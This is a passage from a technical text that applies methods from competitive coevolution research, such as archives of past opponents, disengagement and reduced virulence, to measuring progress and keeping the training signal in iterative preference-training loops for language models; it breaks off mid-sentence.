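The tools for measuring progress all start from the same data. For a preference loop, the developer needs every checkpoint, a set of prompts that training never used, and a held-out judge, which supplied no comparisons during training and preferably comes from a different model family. Each checkpoint answers every prompt. The judge then compares the answers from each pair of checkpoints, in both orders in case it favours the first answer. Four checkpoints make six pairs, so 2,000 prompts require 24,000 judgements.

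The oldest tool is the plot of current individuals against ancestral opponents, or CIAO plot, which Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced in 1995. The best individual of each generation competes against the best opponents of that generation and all earlier ones, and the shading of each cell shows the result. For a preference loop, the equivalent is the lower-left triangle of the table above. For a proposer and a solver, it is each solver checkpoint's score on the problems from its own and earlier rounds.

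Steady progress should produce a smooth gradient in a CIAO plot, with the oldest opponents the easiest to beat, and regular cycling should produce diagonal bands. Of the 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) collected in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 had an irregular tartan pattern, but none had regular bands. Their experiments with rock-paper-scissors players showed that both irregular cycling and random drift can produce tartan, so you can't tell them apart from the plot alone. Preference loops usually have too few rounds to form a visible pattern, so it makes more sense to read the numbers.

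Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament tests each individual against later opponents as well as earlier ones. If one policy plays itself under a symmetric judge, this adds no new comparisons, because M0's result against M3 is the reverse of M3's result against M0. With a proposer and a solver, the added tests are informative because they include old solvers' scores on later problems. If those scores are no lower than the same solvers' scores on early problems, the proposer hasn't made the problems harder for them.

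Averaging the rows of the tournament gives each checkpoint an overall score. In the example, the averages are 46.8, 49.5, 52.0 and 51.8, so M2 scores slightly higher than the final checkpoint. The difference is too small to matter, but it is at least a reason not to pick the last checkpoint automatically.

In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon recommend a coarser version for long runs. They sampled about one generation in ten from runs of 500, which reduced the number of contests by a factor of 100. They also describe the dominance tournament, a method by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen that requires less computation. It keeps a list of dominant strategies, starting with the first champion, and adds a new champion only if it beats every strategy on the list. Here M1 and M2 would join M0 on the list, but M3 would not, because it loses to M0.

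#### Population-differential analysis

Looking only at champions can hide failures in the rest of the population. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, therefore evaluate every candidate against every test. Let $E(C_i,T_k)$ be the average result of candidate generation $i$ against test generation $k$, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and $-1$ for a loss. They compare the newest candidates, $C_i$, with the oldest ones in memory, $C_o$, against each stored generation of tests:

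$$\text{CPerf}_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T_k \in T} \operatorname{sign}\big(E(C_i,T_k) - E(C_o,T_k)\big)$$

The result is $+1$ if the newest generation does better against every stored generation of tests and $-1$ if it does worse against every one. The same measure is calculated for the tests, and the two are averaged. In self-play, candidates and tests are the same checkpoints, so one calculation is enough.

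In the example, M1 and M2 both score $+1$. M3 does better than M0 against M1 and M2, but worse against M0 and M3, so it scores 0. The measure therefore shows a change in round three that the 60% win rates do not show.

The score depends on how much history is kept. Bader-Natal and Pollack explain that researchers can save resources by keeping only a sliding window of recent generations or by storing one generation in every few. If the developer in the example kept only the latest two checkpoints, the score would be $+1$ every round, because the measure would again compare only neighbouring checkpoints. Preference loops with three to six rounds are short enough to keep every checkpoint.

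Sampling 16 answers per prompt from a language model and comparing only the best from each checkpoint would be equivalent to looking only at champions. The best answer might stay as good while the typical answer gets worse. *Towards Metrics and Visualizations Sensitive to Coevolutionary Failures* (Bader-Natal and Pollack, 2005) gives a similar example, which looks like a success in the table of champions but a failure in the table of the whole population. Comparing randomly sampled answers avoids this problem.

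#### Correlation with objective fitness

Edwin de Jong proposed a different check, the objective fitness correlation. It measures the correlation, across the current population, between subjective fitness, the score the algorithm uses for selection, and objective fitness, the candidate's true quality. A high correlation means selection is favouring the better candidates.

In a preference loop, the developer doesn't know the objective fitness, so they use a held-out judge's scores instead. For each prompt, the developer takes the answers that the policy sampled for training, scores them with both the loop's evaluator and the held-out judge, and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose the evaluator scores four answers 2, 4.3, 3 and 3.7, while the held-out judge scores them 3, 3.5, 4 and 2. The rank correlation is zero, but the held-out judge still scores the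 evaluator's top answer above its bottom one, so the training pair is in the right order. For loops that train only on the top and bottom answers, the rate at which the held-out judge agrees with the order of those pairs is probably more useful than the rank correlation.

This also limits what we can conclude from the improved grading that Yuan and colleagues found in their self-rewarding model. Agreement with human rankings can rise on a fixed set of answers while falling on the policy's latest answers. But agreement can also fall without the evaluator getting worse, because when the policy's answers become nearly equal in quality, noise accounts for more of the remaining differences.

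#### Testing against other runs

None of these tools measures global progress if all the opponents come from one run. Miconi and Channon showed this with simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube. They took 50 champions from each of four populations in two independent runs and tested every champion against the other three populations. Several champions from one population had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run, but only some of them also beat almost all of the 150 outside champions. Another population also had champions with perfect records in their own run, but it did poorly against outsiders.

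The closest equivalent for a preference loop is to train a second loop from a different random seed and compare checkpoints across the two. Models from other developers would be more varied opponents. The AlpacaEval scores that Yuan and colleagues reported partly serve this purpose. Every checkpoint faces the same outside opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are comparable between rounds, but one opponent is a small sample of the possible ones.

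### Forgetting

A checkpoint has forgotten how to pass a test if an earlier checkpoint passed it, the current one fails it, and the rounds in between did not reward passing it. The last condition separates forgetting from a trade-off in which the evaluator favoured something incompatible with the old ability.

Nolfi and Floreano observed forgetting in simulated predator and prey robots. They evolved two populations of 100 for 100 generations, testing each robot against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. Prey could move twice as fast as predators but could sense them only at close range. In the master tournament, average performance over ten runs did not rise across the generations. In the best run, the prey evolved a strategy of escaping by moving fast at generation 21, lost it 15 generations later, and evolved it again at generations 58 and 98. The strategy worked against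 predators that chased them, but stopped working once predators evolved to wait. The cycle depended on intransitivity, but the loss required only that the strategy no longer help against current opponents.

Miconi and Channon traced another loss to overspecialisation. One of their creature champions could beat every opponent sampled from the whole run, including those that had not yet evolved, but its population replaced it with a creature that scored slightly better against the current opponent. The other population then evolved a counter that the old champion could have beaten. The loss became visible only at that point, after selection had already removed the old champion.

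Yuan and colleagues reported a drop in ARC-Challenge accuracy that could be forgetting. Their DPO pairs came from open-ended instructions, so they probably did little to reward answering multiple-choice science questions. But the grading prompt might have rewarded a style that hurt performance on the benchmark, which would make the drop a trade-off. Gradient updates can also damage an ability directly by changing weights it depends on. Mixing some science questions into the training comparisons would help separate these explanations. If the drop disappeared, the missing reward would be the most likely cause.

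### Archives of past opponents

The obvious way to prevent forgetting is to keep testing old abilities. Karl Sims's last elite opponent method, a common baseline in coevolution, does not do this, since each candidate plays only the current champion of the other population. Miconi and Channon warn that because the champion changes every generation, selection may change direction too quickly for long-term improvement to accumulate. SPIN similarly trains against its previous checkpoint, but its dataset answers keep the overall target fixed.

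Keeping the champions of the last few generations helps prevent forgetting only over that span. If evolution slows down, those champions may also be nearly identical. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's hall of fame, introduced in 1997, keeps the best individual from every generation, and each candidate plays a random sample from the whole collection.

Nolfi and Floreano tested it by rerunning their predator and prey experiment with ten opponents drawn from all previous generations. Average performance in the master tournament now rose throughout the run and ended near the optimum. The robots used the same kinds of strategies as before, but refined them instead of repeatedly switching. But even in the best run, there were two periods when the prey lost to most of the predators from a few generations earlier.

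A separate experiment makes the archive seem less essential. Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 220-degree field of view and went back to testing against only the previous ten generations. Performance again rose, probably because prey that could see predators coming could refine their escape instead of switching strategies. So whether a system forgets depends partly on what its candidates can learn.

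De Jong's MaxSolve limits the size of the archive and, when the archive is full, removes opponents that are redundant or dominated, meaning another stored opponent does at least as well in every relevant comparison. This assumes that an opponent that beats a strong individual also beats the weaker individuals that the strong one beats. When wins are intransitive, an apparently weak opponent might be the only one that exposes a certain flaw.

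Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack's Nash memory (2003) is designed for intransitive games. It stores a set of strategies and gives each a probability, so that the mixture at least breaks even on average against every strategy in memory. When the search finds a strategy that beats this mixture, the algorithm solves for a new mixture over all the stored strategies and the new one. Strategies that drop out of the mixture go into a reserve of limited size because they may be useful again. In rock-paper-scissors, the memory would end up with all three moves at equal probability. A hall of fame from the same game could contain mostly rock if rock won most generations.

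A developer could build a hall of fame for a preference loop with few extra resources by storing each checkpoint's answers and drawing opponents from all rounds. SPPO's win rate would then be an average over past policies as well as the current one. TPMM-DPO instead averages past checkpoints into the reference model, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't test whether the new policy can beat the old ones. Temporal Self-Rewarding uses past outputs as rejected answers to preserve the training signal.

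### When the archive becomes a fixed target

Nolfi and Floreano saw a drawback in the hall of fame even though it had worked in their experiment. As the archive grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of it, so the selection pressure to adapt to them weakens. Miconi and Channon call this ossification.

The arithmetic is simple. Let $A_t(x)$ be candidate $x$'s average score against an archive of $t$ opponents. Adding one more opponent, $o_{t+1}$, changes the average by

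$$A_{t+1}(x) - A_t(x) = \frac{s(x,o_{t+1}) - A_t(x)}{t+1}$$

With scores between 0 and 1, this change can't exceed $1/(t+1)$. After 1,000 generations, a new opponent can move a candidate's average by at most about a thousandth. By then the scoring function is almost static, so the system is barely coevolutionary under Cartlidge's definition.

A fixed target makes scores from nearby generations roughly comparable. But it is a record of one run's history, and many of the old opponents will be so weak that nearly every candidate beats them. Miconi and Channon report that in some of Nolfi and Floreano's more complex experiments, robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors but lost to robots evolved without one, so historical progress came at the expense of global progress.

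Ossification is a weaker objection for preference loops that run for only a few rounds. Adding one checkpoint to an archive of four can still shift the average by as much as a fifth. The objection matters more for online training, where the policy may change thousands of times. Sampling recent opponents more often would reduce ossification, but would also protect older abilities less.

### Four algorithms on predator and prey robots

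Nolfi and Pagliuca's *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) is the most systematic recent comparison of these remedies. They evolved neural network controllers for simulated robots in a three-metre square arena. A predator had 1,000 time steps to touch its prey, and its score was the fraction of time left when it succeeded. Catching the prey at step 300 gave the predator 0.7 and the prey 0.3. The prey could move slightly faster, which kept the contest from becoming too one-sided.

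They compared four algorithms:

- Archive stored the best robot from each generation and drew ten opponents at random from the whole store, like a hall of fame.
- Maxsolve* capped the archive at 25,000 robots. It divided the run into ten phases and removed robots that another stored robot matched or beat, on average, against opponents from every phase. This was meant to make the original MaxSolve safer for intransitive problems.
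- Archive* evolved ten separate populations that shared one archive, to make the stored opponents more varied.
- Generalist kept no archive of past robots. It maintained 80 parents of each species and repeatedly trained copies of ten of them against ten opponents. After 20 generations it tested the copies against all 80 current opponents and kept only those that outperformed the worst parents.

The Generalist method came from earlier work by Simione and Nolfi (2019). Its final test works like a validation set. A copy might improve against its ten training opponents by exploiting their peculiarities, but it will usually fail the final test if it has become worse against the other 70.

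Each algorithm was run ten times, with a limit of 75 billion simulation steps per run. Nolfi and Pagliuca picked one champion predator and one champion prey from each of the 40 runs and tested every predator against every prey. The last column below comes from a separate test of final-generation robots against opponents from earlier in the run. It gives the number of phases, each a tenth of the run, over which opponents kept getting easier as the test went further back.

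| Algorithm | Parents per species | Predator champions' average score | Prey champions' average score | Phases of consistent historical progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | 0.282 | 0.511 | 4 |
| Maxsolve* | 1 | 0.335 | 0.552 | 4 |
| Archive* | 10 | 0.415 | 0.613 | 3 for predators, 5 for prey |
| Generalist | 80 | 0.572 | 0.720 | 10 |

All four algorithms made historical and global progress over the whole run, but at considerably different rates. Only Generalist improved in every phase. The other three sometimes got worse, though Nolfi and Pagliuca report that this happened less often than progress and don't say how often. For both species, Generalist's champions were significantly better than those from every other method. Archive* was significantly better than Archive, but Maxsolve* was not.

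The researchers also compared the algorithms in pairs, measuring how much better each method's robots did against the other method's opponents than against opponents from their own method. Generalist led the other three by 0.12 to 0.14 in the tests with predators and by 0.23 to 0.27 in the tests with prey.

These results suggest that storing more history is less useful than having varied opponents and checking each improvement against opponents that training didn't use. Archive and Maxsolve* evolved one parent per species at a time, while Archive* divided the same budget among ten. Archive* still did better than Archive, although each of its populations had about a tenth as many generations. Generalist's lead is harder to explain, because it had both the final test and a much larger pool of parents. Giving Generalist only ten parents, or adding its final test to Archive*, would help separate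 the two effects.

One of the champions, an otherwise effective Generalist predator, spun harmlessly in place when it faced an oscillating prey. An agent can improve on average against many opponents and still have a serious weakness against one of them. All the evidence also comes from one simulated task, and Nolfi helped develop the winning method.

For preference loops, the closest counterpart to Generalist's final test would be to accept a new checkpoint only if it also improves in tests with opponents, prompts and judges that the round didn't use. If the developer reused the same held-out judge, the loop would gradually select checkpoints that suit that judge, so the final evaluation would need another one.

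### Pooling preference data across rounds

The best direct evidence about memory in preference training concerns the data used to train the evaluator. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies overoptimisation in loops that retrain the reward model each round. Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's score from the trained reward model keeps rising while the policy's true quality falls.

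A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. It provided a fixed measure of what the loop was supposed to achieve, which real developers lack. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million.

Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
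3. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on the comparisons.
4. They trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a very light KL penalty.

They evaluated the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen prompts. Each configuration had eight random seeds, except one that had four because of limited computing power.

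The experiment varied what carried over between rounds. The proxy could learn from only the newest comparisons, from all comparisons so far, or from a mixed sample the same size as one round's data. The policy could train against the newest proxy or a combination of all the proxies. Each round's policy could start from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous round's policy, or from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights.

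#### What helped

Iteration helped a great deal when each round restarted from the original fine-tuned model. In the first round, gold scores collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from that model passed about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergence, under all three ways of handling the comparisons. The gap between the proxy's scores and the gold model's also narrowed.

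Pooling all the comparisons worked best, and the mixed sample was only slightly better than using the newest data alone. This ranking was already visible in the second round, and the advantage of pooling was clearest between about 50 and 200 nats. Gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and every design still showed a little overoptimisation after four. Wolf and colleagues present most of these results as curves, so the ranking is easier to summarise than the size of the differences.

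Combining old and new reward models was less successful. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each came close to the pooled-data results by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied, which left less room for improvement. Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady gains but couldn't rescue the seeds that had overoptimised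 most.

This last result suggests that in ordinary preference loops, which usually continue from the latest checkpoint, retraining the evaluator may not undo damage already done to the policy. The evidence is indirect, because iterative DPO uses a different loss and often a fresh set of prompts each round.

#### More history or more data?

Pooling may have succeeded because it used more data, rather than because it kept an archive. By round four, the pooled method had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two had 1,000 each. The mixed sample is a better test of memory because it contains comparisons from every round without increasing the total. It performed barely better than using only the newest data. Wolf and colleagues also connect the benefit of pooling to earlier evidence that larger datasets reduce overoptimisation.

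A stronger test would compare training on 4,000 pooled comparisons with training on 4,000 new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. If the pooled data still gave better results, the variety of old answers would explain part of the advantage. Without that test, most of the advantage could come from having more data, so the experiment only weakly supports the value of history itself.

#### How pooled data resembles an archive

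Pooled comparisons work as an archive for the evaluator. Answers from earlier policies serve as tests for the proxy reward model, and each new proxy has to rank them correctly as well as answers from the latest policy. Without the old comparisons, the proxy could lose the ability to recognise a bad answer that the current policy no longer writes, and a later policy might then learn to write it again.

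However, pooling affects the policy only through the reward model, whereas a hall of fame makes each new candidate face old opponents. Combining old reward models is closer to a hall of fame for the policy, particularly in the version that used the lowest score, because the policy then had to satisfy every past reward model. That version needed larger reward models to approach the results of pooling, perhaps because the early reward models were inaccurate and so tested the policy poorly.

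Keeping old comparisons also differs from keeping old opponents. The gold model never changed, so its labels from round one were still correct in round four, and keeping them did not commit the loop to an outdated goal. The newest comparisons fell from 100% of the data in round one to 25% in round four, but each round still added 1,000. By contrast, in a hall of fame with a fixed number of opponents per candidate, keeping old opponents leaves less testing time for new ones.

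Self-judging loops lack this protection. If the policy labels its own answers, pooling the labels preserves the mistakes of earlier, possibly weaker judges. The developer could have the current judge relabel the old answers, which would keep the variety without the old errors. But if the current judge has drifted in the wrong direction, relabelling would spread its errors through the whole archive. An outside judge could detect this by checking a sample of the old pairs.

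#### Whether the loop settles

Wolf and colleagues also relate their loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they will later face. A reward model with parameters $\phi$ leads to a policy, which in turn produces a distribution of prompts and answers $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$. The reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the answers it helped to produce leaves it unchanged:

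$$\phi_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(x,y,\phi)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the reward model's training loss. At this point the evaluator has stopped moving, and the loop's scores would finally be comparable from one round to the next.

A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining will reach a stable point if the loss is well behaved and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the answers. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally breaks the second condition, because a slight change in reward can lead to a very different policy. The shrinking gains after round three might mean their loop was approaching a stable point, but four rounds are too few to tell.

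## Loss of the training signal

A preference loop may stop changing because it has settled on a good policy or because it has run out of informative comparisons. Coevolution researchers call the second case disengagement. Cartlidge illustrates it with school exams. Universities in England and Wales choose applicants by their A-level grades, but in August 2003, 38.9% of mathematics students got an A. The students still differed in ability, but universities could no longer identify the strongest ones from their grades.

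### Ties, optima and small losses

Cartlidge defines a population as fully disengaged when selection can't distinguish its members on any systematic grounds, whichever current opponents they meet. A weaker form, contingent disengagement, occurs when members tie against the opponents they happened to draw but would have scored differently against others. Drawing more opponents helps only with contingent disengagement, but the two forms are hard to tell apart during a run. The same difficulty arises when all the sampled answers to a prompt tie. Sampling more answers might produce a difference, or the policy might get the same score for everything it writes.

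Disengagement can occur without exact ties, because noisy scoring can give candidates different scores even when there is no real difference for selection to act on. Counting ties therefore underestimates disengagement.

Scores also become uniform at the optimum. Once every sorting network in a population sorts every possible list, no test list can defeat a network, so the lists all score the same and drift. Selection still acts on the networks for a while, because a list may expose a faulty mutant. Cartlidge calls this asymmetrical disengagement and warns that it may not last. As the lists drift, they probably become easier to sort and expose fewer faults, so the networks can start to deteriorate too. A developer can't tell from the scores inside the loop whether the candidates are perfect or the tests are uninformative, and has to try problems from outside the loop. If the policy fails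 some of them, it hasn't reached the optimum.

The DPO loss on a pair becomes small when the policy's implicit reward favours the chosen answer by a wide margin, which means that the policy has learned the comparison. If a round starts with the policy identical to its reference model, the initial loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693, on every pair. If the labels were assigned at random, training could not bring the expected loss on new pairs below that figure, although the policy could still memorise its training pairs. A developer can therefore hold out some pairs from each round's training. If training runs long enough and the loss on those pairs stays near 0.693, the comparisons probably carry little information that the policy can use.

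### How selection removes informative tests

Suppose four solvers in the numbers game have values of 48, 50, 52 and 54, and a solver passes a test if its value is higher than the test's. Each test's score is the share of solvers that fail it. The last column shows how many of the six pairs of solvers contain one that passes the test and one that fails it.

| Test value | Solvers that pass | Test's score | Pairs of solvers separated |
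|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 51 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 53 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Selection then proceeds as follows.

1. The test with value 60 has the highest score, so it leaves the most offspring, even though it can't tell any of the solvers apart.
2. The tests with values 49, 51 and 53 leave fewer offspring, so the next generation has more tests that no solver can pass.
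3. More solvers score zero, which weakens the selection among them. They improve more slowly, and the tests pull further ahead.
4. Once no solver passes any test, every solver scores 0 and every test scores 1. Both populations drift.

If a fraction $q$ of $n$ solvers pass a test, the test separates $q(1-q)n^2$ pairs of solvers. The number of pairs is largest when half the solvers pass. Rewarding tests for difficulty therefore makes them more informative until only half the solvers pass, and less informative after that.

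### The biased numbers game

Cartlidge tested this with two populations of 25 strings, called hosts and parasites. Each string started as 100 zeros. Each played five random opponents, and the winners of five-way tournaments became parents. A mutation set a host's bit to 1 with probability 0.5. For parasites, the probability was 0.75 in some runs and 0.9 in others, which made it easier for them to improve.

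In a typical run at 0.75, the populations disengaged briefly around generation 150 and again from generation 250 to 500. Without selection, the hosts drifted towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75. They re-engaged only when chance mutations closed the gap. At 0.9, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged.

Cartlidge also replaced the evolving parasites with random tests spread evenly over the range of difficulty. Most of these were too easy or too hard to distinguish between the hosts, but a few were informative in each generation. The hosts reached about 60 ones, 10 more than they would have reached by mutation alone. Hosts that coevolved with parasites and stayed engaged reached about 90, whereas disengaged hosts fell to about 50.

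A fixed, varied set of prompts wastes much of the training budget on problems that the policy always or never solves, but a trained proposer wastes all of it if every problem it generates is impossible.

### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

The obvious remedy is to stop giving unbeatable tests the most offspring. Christopher Rosin's phantom parasite, introduced in 1997, does this with a small penalty that lowers the score of a test that beats all $N$ of its opponents to about the score of one that beats $N-1$. It leaves all other scores unchanged.

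Cartlidge's own method, reduced virulence, goes further. It is named after the way parasites survive better when they don't kill their hosts too quickly. When Australia introduced the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but milder strains later spread because their hosts lived long enough to pass them on.

The method first divides each test's score by the highest score in that generation, giving a normalised score $x$ between 0 and 1. Its fitness is then

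$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{x}{\lambda}\right)^2, \qquad 0.5 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The second form shows that fitness peaks at 1 when $x = \lambda$ and falls on either side. Cartlidge calls the following three settings maximum, moderate and null virulence.

| Normalised score $x$ | Maximum, $\lambda = 1$ | Moderate, $\lambda = 0.75$ | Null, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
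|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the tests rank the same as under the ordinary method. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a test that beats everyone ranks below one that wins three quarters as often. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the test that beats everyone ties for last with a test that never wins.

Moderate virulence kept the populations engaged throughout the illustrative runs at both levels of bias. Cartlidge then compared the methods in batches of 50 runs of 600 generations each, varying the bias, the mutation rate and the strength of selection. Lower virulence reduced the number of disengaged generations, especially when the bias was large. The phantom parasite worked better than ordinary scoring but worse than moderate or null virulence under strong bias, and it was more sensitive to the mutation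 rate.

Reduced virulence doesn't help populations that have already disengaged. Cartlidge started 30 runs in a disengaged state and found that virulence made no difference to how long the populations took to re-engage. This is because, when every test beats every host, every test has $x = 1$ and the formula gives them all the same fitness, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The method can help only while at least one test still loses sometimes.

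Reducing virulence can also weaken selection too much. To measure this effect, Cartlidge ran a version of the game in which a single population played against itself, so it couldn't disengage. By generation 600, the population averaged 99.1 ones with maximum virulence, 94.8 with moderate and 75.1 with null. The same individuals acted as candidates and tests, so the penalty for winning too often fell on the candidates as well. Selection should weaken less when only the tests face the penalty, but the experiment didn't measure how much less.

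The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the bias, which is usually unknown and may change during a run. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a later version, autonomous virulence adaptation, which adjusts it automatically:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \mu\,\Delta_{t-1} + \alpha(1-\mu)(\tau - \bar X_t)$$

$\bar X_t$ is the population's mean normalised score. The recommended settings are $\alpha = 0.0125$, $\mu = 0.3$ and a target $\tau$ of 0.56. If the mean stays at 0.96, virulence falls by about 0.005 per generation, so it takes about 100 generations to fall from 1 to 0.5. A faster rule in the first few generations deals with extreme bias. According to Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, earlier experiments with this version produced high-performing sorting networks and maze navigators with much less computation than archive methods.

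Another approach is to reward tests directly for distinguishing between candidates. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack's friendly competitor method, which requires a third population, gives a test a high score if it is easy for a "friendly" population of solvers and hard for a "hostile" one. Cartlidge also considered rewarding each test for the spread of scores it produces among its opponents, but preferred reduced virulence because it usually needs less computation and has an adjustable setting.

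### Substitution of the fittest

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed a method with no settings to tune, substitution of the fittest, which slows the leading population and speeds up the trailing one. It measures the gap $\delta$ between the two populations' mean scores and intervenes whenever the gap has grown since the previous generation. The number of individuals it replaces in a population of size $n$ is

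$$\kappa = n\,\delta^{1/\delta}$$

The method replaces the $\kappa$ best individuals in the leading population with copies of its $\kappa$ worst, and does the reverse in the trailing population. It then subtracts $\delta$ from every score in the leading population and adds it to every score in the trailing one, keeping all scores between 0 and 1. It replaces less than 2% of each population when the gap is 0.3, and a quarter when the gap is 0.5.

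When $\kappa$ is more than half the population, only $n - \kappa$ individuals effectively change. The intervention is therefore strongest at a gap of about 0.64 and has no effect at a gap of 1. Like reduced virulence, it can prevent disengagement but can't reverse it once it is complete.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared substitution with autonomous virulence adaptation in the numbers game, using 50 combinations of host and parasite bias and running each combination 50 times for 1,000 generations. The populations stayed engaged in all 50 runs for 38 of the combinations with substitution, but for only 12 with virulence adaptation. The hosts were still about equally successful under both methods, reaching the optimum in at least 40 of the 50 runs for 20 combinations with substitution and 21 with virulence adaptation.

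Engagement differed partly because, under virulence adaptation, the populations often disengaged only after the hosts had reached the optimum, when disengagement no longer mattered for finding a solution. Earlier researchers had also calibrated virulence adaptation for shorter runs and a narrower range of biases. Substitution sometimes wiped out a whole line of unusually strong parasites at once, and Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge worry that such sudden changes could cause disengagement in more realistic problems.

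### Ties in a preference loop

A preference loop can lose its signal without any opponent pulling ahead. Suppose the policy writes four answers to each prompt, and each one independently scores 5 with probability $p$ and 4 otherwise. The prompt yields a usable pair unless all four scores are equal, so the chance of a usable pair is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

At $p = 0.5$, 87.5% of prompts yield a pair. This falls to 34.4% at $p = 0.9$ and 7.8% at $p = 0.98$, where the loop would need about 64,000 prompts to produce 5,000 pairs. Writing 16 answers per prompt instead of four would raise that yield to 27.6%. The formula is symmetric, so prompts on which the policy almost always scores 4 yield equally few pairs.

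Noise makes this worse. Suppose the judge mistakes a 4 for a 5, or a 5 for a 4, in 2% of cases. When half the answers deserve a 5, about 2% of the answers that receive a 4 deserved better. When 98% deserve a 5, the judge is just as accurate, but so few answers deserve a 4 that half of all rejected answers are misjudged good ones. Noise also breaks ties, which raises the share of prompts with a pair from 7.8% to 14.8%, but about half of those pairs compare two equally good answers.

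Averaging several grades for each answer, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces noise and makes exact ties less common. But if two answers are equally good, a difference between their averages is still only noise.

### Temporal Self-Rewarding

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured how the training signal changed over four rounds of a self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the chosen and rejected answers on the same five-point scale, and the average gap between their scores shrank ninefold. Llama's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

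Their explanation is that the best and worst answers improve together, because both come from the current policy. To keep them apart, each round of their method takes answers from three versions of the model:

1. The current policy and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current policy scores all 14.
2. The current policy's highest-scoring answer is the chosen answer. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the 14, so it can come from either model.
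3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current policy gives one of them a higher score than the chosen answer, it becomes the new chosen answer. The rejected answer stays the same.
5. DPO on the revised pairs turns the current policy into the next checkpoint, and the future model is no longer needed.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, ordinary self-rewarding finished with a win rate of 19.69% and the new method with 29.44%. The new method's answers were about 10% longer, but most of its advantage remained after adjusting for length (19.92% versus 27.94%).

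Nearly all of the improvement in the unadjusted win rate came from the old rejected answers. When the researchers ran the loop for four rounds without the future model, the win rate reached 29.06%.

| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding | With initial model's rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99 | 11.61 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 15.71 | 19.69 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 17.08 | 27.20 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 19.69 | 29.06 | 9.37 |

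This pattern fits a weakening signal. In the first round, the current policy is the initial model, so the method only adds seven more answers from the same source, and the improvement is small. The advantage appears in the second round, once the two models differ.

The ordinary loop's win rate still rose in every round, by 5.0, 4.7, 1.4 and 2.6 points, while the score gap shrank ninefold. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder technical questions, fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, but this is within the margin of error. The five-point scale may also exaggerate the loss of signal, because two excellent answers can both score close to 5 and still differ in important ways.

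The improvement varied considerably across other models. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 35.90% with the new method, compared with 18.14% for ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 70B reached 33.66%, compared with 32.91%, though the difference grew to about 3 points after adjusting for length. The largest model may have lost less of its training signal, or old rejected answers may have been less useful for training it.

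Using old answers can also maintain a score gap without giving the loop the information it needs. Suppose all seven of the current policy's answers get a 5. An ordinary loop drops the prompt. The new method pairs one of these answers with a poor answer from the initial model, which teaches the policy to be less like the initial model but gives no information about which of its current answers is best. Similarly, in coevolution, an old opponent that every candidate beats gives no information about which candidate is best. The results suggest that moving away from the initial model was still useful after two or three rounds, but this should matter less as the policy moves further from it. With old rejected answers, the fourth round added only 1.9 points.

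#### Does the gradient vanish?

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the signal fades. It says that for any pair of answers with internal representations $h_w$ and $h_l$,

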